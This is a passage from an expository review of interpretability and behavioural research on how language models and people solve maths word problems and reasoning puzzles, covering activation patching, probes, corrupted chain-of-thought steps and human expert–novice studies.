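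The second experiment put the same written solution after each question. The solution was complete for the shorter question but lacked a step for the longer one, so the model should announce its answer after the shorter question and continue calculating after the longer one. The researchers patched only the last token of the solution. Patching at layer 30 barely moved the model toward stopping (0.08), but patching at layer 36 had nearly the full effect (0.88).

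They also repeated the first experiment with pairs from the same template, which required the same operations on different numbers. This time the effect fell sharply at layer 40, from 0.62 to 0.26. It was already well below 1 by then, so the numbers didn't all move at once. Still, the method was the same and only the difference between the paired problems had changed, so this is good evidence that the model extracts operations and numbers at different points.

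### What an irrelevant clause disrupts

Qu and Gomes next took problems that the model solved with neutral filler but failed with a misleading clause, and replaced the representation of the misleading question with that of the neutral one. The patch had its full effect up to layer 22, but the effect faded over the planning layers and was almost gone (0.10) by layer 36. If the model had planned correctly but used a wrong number, the effect should have lasted until about layer 40. In the kiwi problem, the corresponding mistake would be planning to subtract the small kiwis, rather than confusing the 5 with the 44.

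To find the attention heads involved, the researchers located the first sentence in each faulty solution that used a number from the clause. They then calculated how much each head, by attending to the clause, raised or lowered the score of that sentence's first token. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads raised the score and 134 lowered it.

Setting all 297 planning heads to zero reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% on problems that the model had previously solved. Removing 297 random heads from other layers left it at 98%. The two removals also led to different kinds of errors. In one problem, fog advances 3 miles every 398 minutes, and the model must find how long it takes to cross a city 42 miles wide. The correct answer is 5,572 minutes. Without the random heads, the model chose the right operations but made a small calculation error and answered 5,570. Without the planning heads, it answered 398.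 Two people classified 60 faulty solutions from each condition without knowing which heads were missing. They agreed that 91% were planning errors when the planning heads were missing, compared with 10% when the random heads were missing.

The researchers also tried to repair the failures by doubling the output of a set of heads. The table shows the percentage of previously failed problems, all with irrelevant clauses, that each model solved after this change.

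| Heads doubled | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that lowered the score | 51 | 31 | 26 |
| Those that raised the score | 33 | 37 | 24 |
| Random heads from other layers | 19 | 22 | 21 |

For Llama, doubling the 134 heads that worked against the clause recovered half of the failures. But doubling random heads recovered 19%, so much of the gain could come from disturbing a computation that was already failing. Doubling the heads that worked in favour of the clause should have increased failures, yet it recovered 33%. Qu and Gomes reply that their scores measure only a head's direct effect on one token, while doubling changes everything the head does during the solution. That is reasonable, but it also means that doubling doesn't isolate how the heads process irrelevant information.

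In Gemma, the heads that favoured the clause produced the larger recovery, and in Qwen neither set clearly beat the random heads. The evidence that the clause disrupts planning is much stronger than the evidence for this way of fixing it. Because the random heads came from outside the planning layers, the comparison shows that these layers matter but is weaker evidence that the researchers picked the right heads within them.

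The stages replicated better. Gemma and Qwen went through the same four stages in the same order as Llama, although Qwen reached the first boundary almost halfway through its layers and Llama about a quarter of the way. On SVAMP, Llama's probes changed at the same layers as before. The researchers also tried questions about fictional family trees, such as who someone's mother's husband is. Probes could easily detect words for relations by layer 22, and began to distinguish the names needed for the answer at layer 39. The researchers call this result a proof of concept because they used only probes and found binding harder to separate from computation.

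### Small models and the relations they don't need

The stages describe a path from a question to its answer, but a situation model should also contain relations that the question doesn't ask about. Someone who has read about the two butter shops, for example, could say which is cheaper even if the question didn't ask for the price. The best evidence of such relations in language models comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated problems.

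The problems describe quantities such as the number of daypacks in each dance studio at a school. Each sentence defines one quantity in terms of others, the sentences come in random order, and some are irrelevant. The researchers kept the arithmetic easy by replacing every result with its remainder after division by 23, so that 17 + 13 gives 7. The training solutions contained only the necessary steps.

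The models reached 99% accuracy on new problems of the same kind. They also solved most problems that required more steps than any they had trained on, so they can't simply have memorised solutions. They almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need. For example, if a problem defines X as 3 + 2, E as 3 + X and Y as X + 2, and asks for Y, the model calculates X and Y but not E. It has to select these steps before it writes them, without first working backwards from the question in writing.

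Probes could predict which quantities were necessary to solve the problem before the model had written anything. They could also predict whether one quantity depended on another, even for unnecessary quantities and before the model had seen the question. Accuracy was about 98% or better. The training solutions did not require the models to track these extra dependencies.

When a model calculated a quantity it didn't need, the probe had usually labelled that quantity as necessary beforehand. This suggests that the probes were detecting something the model relied on, but the evidence is only correlational, because the researchers didn't change the representation to see whether the solution would change too.

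The probe results also don't show whether the model had stored the dependency between two quantities as it read the problem, because the researchers added the quantities' names to the end of the text and read the residual stream there. The model could have worked out the dependency only when it reached those names. The same procedure worked far less well on an untrained model, so the ability came from the model's training rather than the probe's.

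### Plans, equations and situations

A plan like (x − y − z) × u is more than a keyword match because it combines several operations and works for any numbers. Cheng's patches also show that a model can carry an operation from one story to another. A solver that mapped isolated words to operations and used every number would be misled by filler that contains a number, but Llama mostly isn't.

Sentence-by-sentence translation could also produce such a plan. Bobrow's program STUDENT turned sentences into equations, which would have served as a plan for Janet's eggs without any representation of eggs. The small models' record of which quantities depend on which is likewise close to a list of equations, although the models also had to learn facts such as that a daypack is a kind of backpack. They come close to having a situation model as Kintsch's theory defines it, since the theory requires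 little more than objects, owners, numbers and relations, but they have nothing like one if the term requires picturing the scene, such as Steve sawing planks.

The disappearance of names at layer 22 is also ambiguous. Qu and Gomes interpret it as the removal of surface detail from an intact structure. But in Hegarty's account of human solvers, the shortcut fails because it discards the names, so the solver can no longer tell which shop is cheaper. The right interpretation depends on whether the model used the names before dropping them. The names also vanish only from the position the researchers examined. When the model was about to write out a solution, names became easier to detect again at layer 40, presumably because it would need them.

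The similarity measurements don't settle the question either. They show that problems from different templates diverge, but those templates differ in vocabulary as well as structure. A more direct test would compare problems that have the same structure but involve different objects. If layer 22 contains an abstract schema, it should represent a problem about selling leftover eggs much like one about selling leftover apples.

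The apple problems from the keyword test would make a still better one. Researchers could compare three sentences:

- Alice has 3 more apples than Bob.
- Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice.
- Bob has 3 more apples than Alice.

The first two problems describe the same situation with different keywords, while the first and third share a keyword but describe opposite situations. If the residual stream in the planning layers groups the first two together, and patching activations between them leaves the answer unchanged, the model isn't following the keyword. To test whether it represents more than an equation, researchers could patch in the opposite relation and ask several questions, such as who has more apples and who would have to give some away to make the numbers equal. If the solver uses a single situation model, all the answers should change together.

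Researchers could learn more from the planks problem, because its difficulty isn't in the equation. When a model answers 10, they could probe its activations for information about the half-metre leftovers. If they found it, and patching showed that it affected other answers, the model would resemble a pupil who understands the sawing but follows the rules of school exercises.

This evidence all comes from open models that are well behind the strongest ones, because researchers outside the companies can't patch a model whose internal values they can't access. This limitation matters because irrelevant sentences had almost no effect on o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash in Golsefid's study, and those models may go through the same stages with a more reliable plan or do something different. Long chains of thought also spread a solution over thousands of tokens, while most of the patching experiments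 examine a few positions.

### Corrupting the written steps

Researchers can also change the written solution to see whether the answer depends on it. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half of the total. The researchers changed 42 + 14 = 56 to 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

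An error of this kind lowered accuracy by 58 points in Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, and by 35 points in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none. In a problem where 40 − 7 was given as 89, Gemini's response identified the mistake and used 33.

If the answer changes when a step is corrupted, the written text must have influenced the computation. If the answer stays the same, the model may have checked the step and corrected it, as Gemini did openly, or the step may have had little effect on the answer. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model's own chain of thought is faithful. The researchers also supplied the text themselves, and a model may treat a solution it has been given differently from one it writes.

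Added text can also make a model misread the story rather than miscalculate. In another condition, the researchers left the correct sum in place and added that the problem's author believed something absurd, such as 40 + 5 = 4. A Mistral model with 8 billion parameters didn't adopt the false sum, but it interpreted adding 5 squats a day as adding 5, then 10, then 15, and answered 60 instead of 45.

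Qu and Gomes's measurements suggest that Llama-3.3-70B uses the steps it writes to reach its answer when a problem is hard enough to need several steps. Just before the model began a chain of thought, probes detected neither the numbers it would use nor the final answer much better than chance. If it had already solved the problem and was about to write a justification, the answer should probably have been detectable. On easy problems, the model can find the answer before writing anything, and its chain of thought could then describe a method it hadn't used.

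### Predicting which answers will survive a change

If internal signals show how a model solves a problem, they should help predict when its success is fragile. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, tests this with olympiad problems. An entrant's program receives a problem and a model that solves it, and has to predict whether the model will still succeed after changes such as new names, rephrasing or irrelevant facts. This task is narrower than the one described on the competition's website, which asks entrants to tell which AI "truly understands the problem" and which is faking it.

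Štefánik and colleagues built two simple systems for entrants to improve on. A probe on the model's internal values was right 58.4% of the time (±7.5 points), barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence during its chain of thought reached 69.2% (±10.1 points). This is more promising, but a model can be less confident because a problem is hard, whatever method it uses.

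The final results are due at a workshop scheduled for 11 December 2026. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, a report by one team of entrants (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard those results may be to interpret. The team found that the 58.4% depended on picking the layer that happened to do best. The average over all layers was 50.1%, and choosing the layer without looking at the test cases gave 55.2%.

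Their own entry used probes to estimate how long a model would need to reason about a problem, and predicted that easier problems would be more robust. It was right on 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 when using only the length of the problem and 18 when giving every problem for a model the same label. That result is probably too favourable, because the team chose the direction of the prediction by looking at the same 34 cases. On the organisers' hidden validation cases, the entry was right on 10 of 14 in the track for small models and 14 of 21 in the main track, only slightly better than the 9 and 12 that constant labels got right.

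The prediction held on the olympiad problems, where the probe had an 88% chance of rating a robust case as easier than a fragile one. It failed on an older set of competition-style problems, where the chance was only 35%, so the problems rated easy tended to be the fragile ones. When the researchers pushed one model's internal values in the direction that the probe associated with difficulty, the probe's later readings changed but the model reasoned for just as long. At the strength they tested, the model didn't seem to use the difficulty information that the probe had found.

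The labels are less informative about a model's method than the competition's description suggests. Whenever two of the models had a label for the same olympiad problem, the labels agreed. A program can therefore score well by recognising fragile problems, without detecting anything about how a particular model solves them.

Ishraq and colleagues also found that the change that most often made a problem count as fragile was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the right response was to say it had no solution. Surface changes such as different names or typing errors rarely mattered, though this analysis covers only seven problems. In a separate test with contradictory problems, a 7-billion-parameter model called Skywork never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem.

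## Whether human reasoning is a fair standard

Researchers who describe a language model's errors as "pattern matching" often compare the model with a competent person who works from a problem's structure and ignores its surface. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, had such a person in mind. Weaker human solvers do seem to depend more on keywords than stronger ones, but research suggests that skilled people also use surface features constantly.

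### How physicists sort problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects in them, such as "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students grouped them by the physical law they would use, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems had no objects in common.

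The researchers then wrote 20 problems in which the same apparatus could require different laws. One novice put two of them under "Conservation of Energy" because their stories mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. Adding because a problem contains the word "more" is a similar mistake.

These results fit the usual contrast between experts and novices, but other parts of the study complicate it. When eight graduate students and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the graduate students' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. One expert who thought aloud named a possible law after reading, on average, only a fifth of each problem. In a problem that asks how far a spring compresses when a block falls onto it, the expert thought of conservation of energy on reading that the block was dropped from a height, before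 reaching any mention of the spring.

So the expert also responded to a surface cue, but then read on to check that the problem had a definite beginning and end and that no energy was lost. A novice connected "dropped" with the formula for weight and "spring" with the formula for a spring's force, and set the two equal. That gives the point where the forces balance, but the block is still moving there, so the spring compresses further.

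Experts also seem to know when a method applies. Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes to describe problems involving an inclined plane. One novice listed angles, masses and friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. The experts named the laws they might use and the conditions for using them.

These think-aloud results come from two people in each group, and the sorting task had only eight per group. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to three whole classes and got results that contrast with those of the 1981 study. Experts and novices also differ less sharply than the study's fame suggests. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts judged mainly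 by deep structure but did clearly worse when surface similarity interfered. Novices relied mainly on surface features but could use principles.

### Recognising a river problem from its opening words

People with practice at algebra problems make even quicker guesses. Hinsley, Hayes and Simon (1977) found that some people could identify a problem's type from only an opening phrase about a river steamer. They expected to compare the boat's speed upstream and downstream, and could describe the rest of the problem before hearing it.

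That could be recognition of a structure or just of a topic. Blessing (1992), in *How Content Affects the Categorization and Problem Solving of Algebra Word Problems*, points out that every problem in their categorisation study had the usual content for its type, so the river problems really were about rivers. Blessing and Ross (1994), in *Problem Content Affects the Categorization and Solutions of Problems*, separated the two by writing sets of three problems with the same structure and solution but different stories. A problem about distance, speed and time could have its typical story (cars driving), a neutral one, or a misleading one that suggested a problem about interest on money.

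The participants were graduates of a specialist mathematics and science school. Twelve read the problems phrase by phrase and tried to name each problem's type, and another 24 solved the problems.

| | Typical story | Neutral story | Misleading story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text needed to recognise the type | 29% | 55% | 79% |
| Problems recognised by the end | 48 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
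| Average score for the solution, out of 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Average time to write the equation | 1.06 min | 1.19 min | 1.63 min |

A misleading story made these capable solvers slower and less accurate, although the mathematics was the same. They still recognised nearly three-quarters of the misleading problems by the end, so they could usually abandon a wrong first guess.

Blessing and Ross argue that we should expect experienced solvers to use a problem's story, since in textbooks the story usually predicts the method.

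In a third experiment, they added a lot of irrelevant information to the typical and neutral problems and gave them to 16 new participants from the same school. The average score was 0.66 with the typical story, 0.07 lower than in the earlier experiment, and 0.58 with the neutral one, 0.19 lower. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the researchers excluded a few badly worded problems and their counterparts. The longer texts also left less time for solving within the three-minute limit. Still, the experiment provides some of the human evidence that tests like GSM-NoOp lack, and it suggests that irrelevant facts can noticeably lower the scores of mathematically able people.

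### When a shortcut is justified

Some shortcuts show understanding. To calculate 98 × 14, a person can take 100 × 14 = 1,400 and subtract 2 × 14 = 28 to get 1,372. The rules of multiplication guarantee the answer, and the method saves work because 98 is close to 100. It would save nothing for 73 × 14. The word "more" never guarantees that addition is right, and a mention of a river steamer makes one type of problem likely but not certain. One way to test whether a solver understands a shortcut is to see if they can tell when it stops working.

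Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SenseMath*, tested this in five language models, all small or fairly old. They wrote 4,800 arithmetic questions in matched versions with a strong shortcut, a weak one or none. When they asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning about four-digit numbers, the models used an available shortcut in only 20% to 39% of their answers. When they asked for easy calculations and number sense, without naming any particular trick, the models used one in 68% to 86%. So the models often didn't use an available shortcut by default.

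The models were much worse at judging whether a shortcut existed. When asked if it could solve a problem significantly faster by mental arithmetic or a clever observation, GPT-4o-mini answered yes every time. It scored 66% because about two-thirds of the problems had a strong shortcut. No other model scored higher. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered no on only 16% of the problems without a strong shortcut, and Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on those problems, did so on 21%.

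Some of those yes answers may have been reasonable. Many people would solve 47 × 40, a published example of a problem without a shortcut, by working out 47 × 4 = 188 in their heads and adding a zero. Another example is a multiple-choice question about 33 × 87 in which supposedly no option can be eliminated, but the last digit has to be 1, which rules out two of the four. The researchers filtered the problems before this test, so it is hard to know how many like these remained.

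The models' calculations are better evidence of misuse. Encouraging Qwen3-8B to use number sense barely changed its accuracy when a strong shortcut existed, but lowered it by 8 to 10 points when the shortcut was weak or missing. GPT-4.1-mini improved by about 9 points on all three kinds of problem. It apparently handled shortcuts well in practice, though its explicit judgments about when they applied were poor. Zhuang and colleagues had no human comparison group, so the results don't show whether people's judgments would be better.

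### Believable conclusions

Logic puzzles offer a cleaner comparison, because an argument's form determines whether it is valid. Suppose all students read, and some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers could all be other people. Many people accept the argument anyway, but far fewer accept an argument of the same form which concludes that some students are professors. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

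In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave new problems of this sort to people and to several older models, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both groups judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. On much easier inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, believability had no clear effect on accuracy. Similarly, the consistency effect in word problems tends to appear only when a problem is hard enough for the solver.

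They also used a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, a person needs to turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. Even academic mathematicians have scored below 50% on puzzles like this. The puzzle is easier when the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16" and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Realistic rules helped both people and models, though for two of the five models the improvement was only marginally significant.

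The models' wrong answers differed slightly from people's. People more often picked the two cards named in the rule, while models more often picked a card the rule didn't cover, such as F. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the underlying processes may differ, but suggest that abstract reasoning in both people and models is a matter of degree and depends on content.

A language model can be more accurate than people and still make similar errors. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested both on arguments whose content gave no hint of the answer. When an argument had a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about three-quarters of the time, but the models shared some of people's most confident mistakes. When told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists,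 most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This is wrong because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, which only 3% of people gave. The larger models were usually more accurate than the smaller ones, but they also matched people more closely in which arguments they got confidently wrong.

### Coffee, stew and a stove

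Everyday situations are closer to word problems than card puzzles are. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a 2026 study by Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan, compared 142 people with 46 language models on 433 short questions about cause and effect, position and direction. People averaged 71% correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers to each question.

In one set of questions, something is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver has to say whether the thing on the table gets warmer or colder. It should get colder, because it isn't on the stove. 79% of people gave that answer when it was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

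Models did poorly on many of the same questions as people. The researchers divided the questions into 22 groups by topic and format, and measured how strongly Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, preferred the right answer in each. That preference had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was much weaker, at 0.40, for 96 questions that varied only the object within each scenario, as with the coffee and the stew.

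The stew result is so lopsided that people probably didn't just fail to work out the answer, since some of them would then have guessed right. Nearly everyone seems to have understood the question in the same way, perhaps imagining that Ali was about to heat up dinner. Coffee is usually in a cup and ready to drink, so people would be less likely to connect it with the stove. On this reading, people did build a situation model, but they filled it in with what usually happens.

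Other questions in the study also have debatable answers. The table gives five examples, with the answer the researchers counted as correct for each. About 18 people answered each question, so the percentages are rough.

| Situation and question | "Correct" answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| A painting is in front of Ali, who turns around. Where is it now? | Behind Ali | 91% |
| Ali sits in a wagon and pushes on it. Does it move? | No | 25% |
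| Ali stands behind a statue and turns around. Where is Ali now? | Behind the statue | 31% |
| Ali bumps a wine glass and wine spills on the floor. Where was the glass? | On the floor | 27% |
| A bowling ball is close to Ali, who throws it. Where is it now? | Close to Ali | 10% |

Most people got the wagon question wrong, although it has a fairly clear answer. But the answers marked wrong on the wine and ball questions are reasonable, because wine can reach the floor from a table and a thrown ball normally ends up further away. Counting those answers as errors makes people look worse at reasoning than they are.

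Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity and reply that they asked only which answer was *more* likely. That doesn't answer the objection to the bowling ball question, but their questions about compass directions give them a stronger reply. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, it is still north of Ali. This is unambiguous, yet people were right on only 58% of the questions about compass directions and nearby objects. They did slightly better, at 64%, when the landmark was a distant city. People are used to thinking of cities as north or south of them, and of paintings as in front of or behind them.

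The researchers also ran a retest to see if people were just careless. They gave the questions to a second group of 70 people (the methods section says 49) and later repeated the ones each person had got wrong. The correlation between people's first and second scores was 0.60. A wrong first answer made a wrong second answer more likely by a factor of 3.84, and people also wrote explanations defending their mistakes. If the researchers repeated only the missed questions, they had no correct first answers for comparison, so it is unclear how they estimated this factor. The retest is evidence against pure guessing. But somebody who understood an ambiguous question differently from its author would also repeat the "error" and defend it, so consistency alone doesn't show that people were matching patterns.

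### Attention heads that respond to content

The researchers couldn't observe people's reasoning directly, so they looked for the source of the resemblance inside the models. They made two kinds of change to each question. The first kind changed the right answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and the second kind didn't, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. For each attention head, they patched in its activity from an altered question and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer moved. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if the first kind of change had more effect through it, and content-sensitive if the second kind did.

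Studdiford and Lupyan then disabled increasing numbers of attention heads. Disabling content-sensitive heads reduced the match with human answers more than disabling random heads did, while disabling abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less. The pattern held in Gemma 4 12B and on average across 15 models. They conclude that the models resemble people because the models match patterns, even though they also represent abstract relations.

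The labels don't quite support that conclusion. Even a solver with a perfect situation model would need to know whether the thing on the table was coffee or a painting. A head that carried this information would count as content-sensitive even if it supplied the objects for a situation model. The experiment shows which information the resemblance depends on, but it gives much less evidence about how the model uses that information.

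Part of the result for the coffee and stew questions follows from the design. Only the object changes within each scenario, so only parts of the model that respond to the object can help it reproduce the differences in people's answers. The result for the main set of questions is more informative because their relations vary too.

General damage could also explain some of the effect. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where disabling them can disrupt everything that follows, while the random heads came from all over the model. Across the 15 models, disabling content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than disabling random ones. But in Gemma 4 12B alone, the appendix seems to show that disabling random heads lowered accuracy more, while disabling content-sensitive heads still sharply reduced the match with people. So general damage doesn't look like the whole explanation.

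### Competence and performance

People and models may share these errors because both mainly match patterns and only occasionally reason abstractly. Alternatively, both may have an abstract competence that their performance often hides, where competence is what a solver's knowledge makes possible and performance is what the solver does on a particular task. For example, a person who knows that turning around doesn't change where north is may still answer "south" in a hurry.

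Studdiford and Lupyan favour the pattern-matching account. They argue that people's errors are too consistent and predictable to dismiss as lapses, and that matching on content makes sense in everyday life, where details usually matter. For example, a stew near a stove generally does get warmer. They don't deny that people have abstract models of the world, and they note that someone who makes such an error can step back and see it.

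That ability to step back is the best evidence for hidden competence. The sixth graders who misjudged the buses on paper ordered the right number of minivans by telephone, and the models in *SenseMath* used far more shortcuts after a change of instructions, though neither group had been taught anything new in between. In the card puzzle, people who took longer were more accurate, and the slowest 15% did better than chance on the realistic rules but not on the abstract ones. Offering some participants a bonus made no significant difference. Time and effort seem to help more when the content is familiar, which also fits the pattern-matching account.

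Both readings can become too flexible to test, because anyone can attribute a failure to performance or a success to matching a more abstract pattern. But they predict different results when the conditions change without the solver being taught anything. If people answered the compass questions correctly after being told to draw a map, they already had the competence. If they drew the map correctly and still answered "south", their knowledge of directions wasn't controlling their answers. For language models, researchers could compare a quick answer with one written after long reasoning on the same question.

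### More accurate and less like people

The strongest models in the 2026 comparison, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, while people averaged 71%. Part of that lead comes from agreeing with the researchers' answers, which were sometimes debatable, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The two models' answers also matched people's less closely than those of some weaker models did.

Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models still match patterns but have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task. They say they couldn't inspect the models' internal computation, so this is a guess. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer reasoning on questions that more people got wrong, so it may have run into some of the same difficulties and overcome them, as people sometimes do when they take longer.

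Whether human reasoning is a fair standard depends on the claim. If someone says that a model can't be reasoning because an irrelevant change of content alters its answer, the model should be compared with real people, who often fail that test too. If the question is whether a model can be trusted with a calculation, human error is irrelevant, and the model should get the answer right whatever the story is about. The everyday questions also leave much more unsaid than a good word problem does, so people's mistakes about stew don't show that they would subtract five small kiwis in a word problem.
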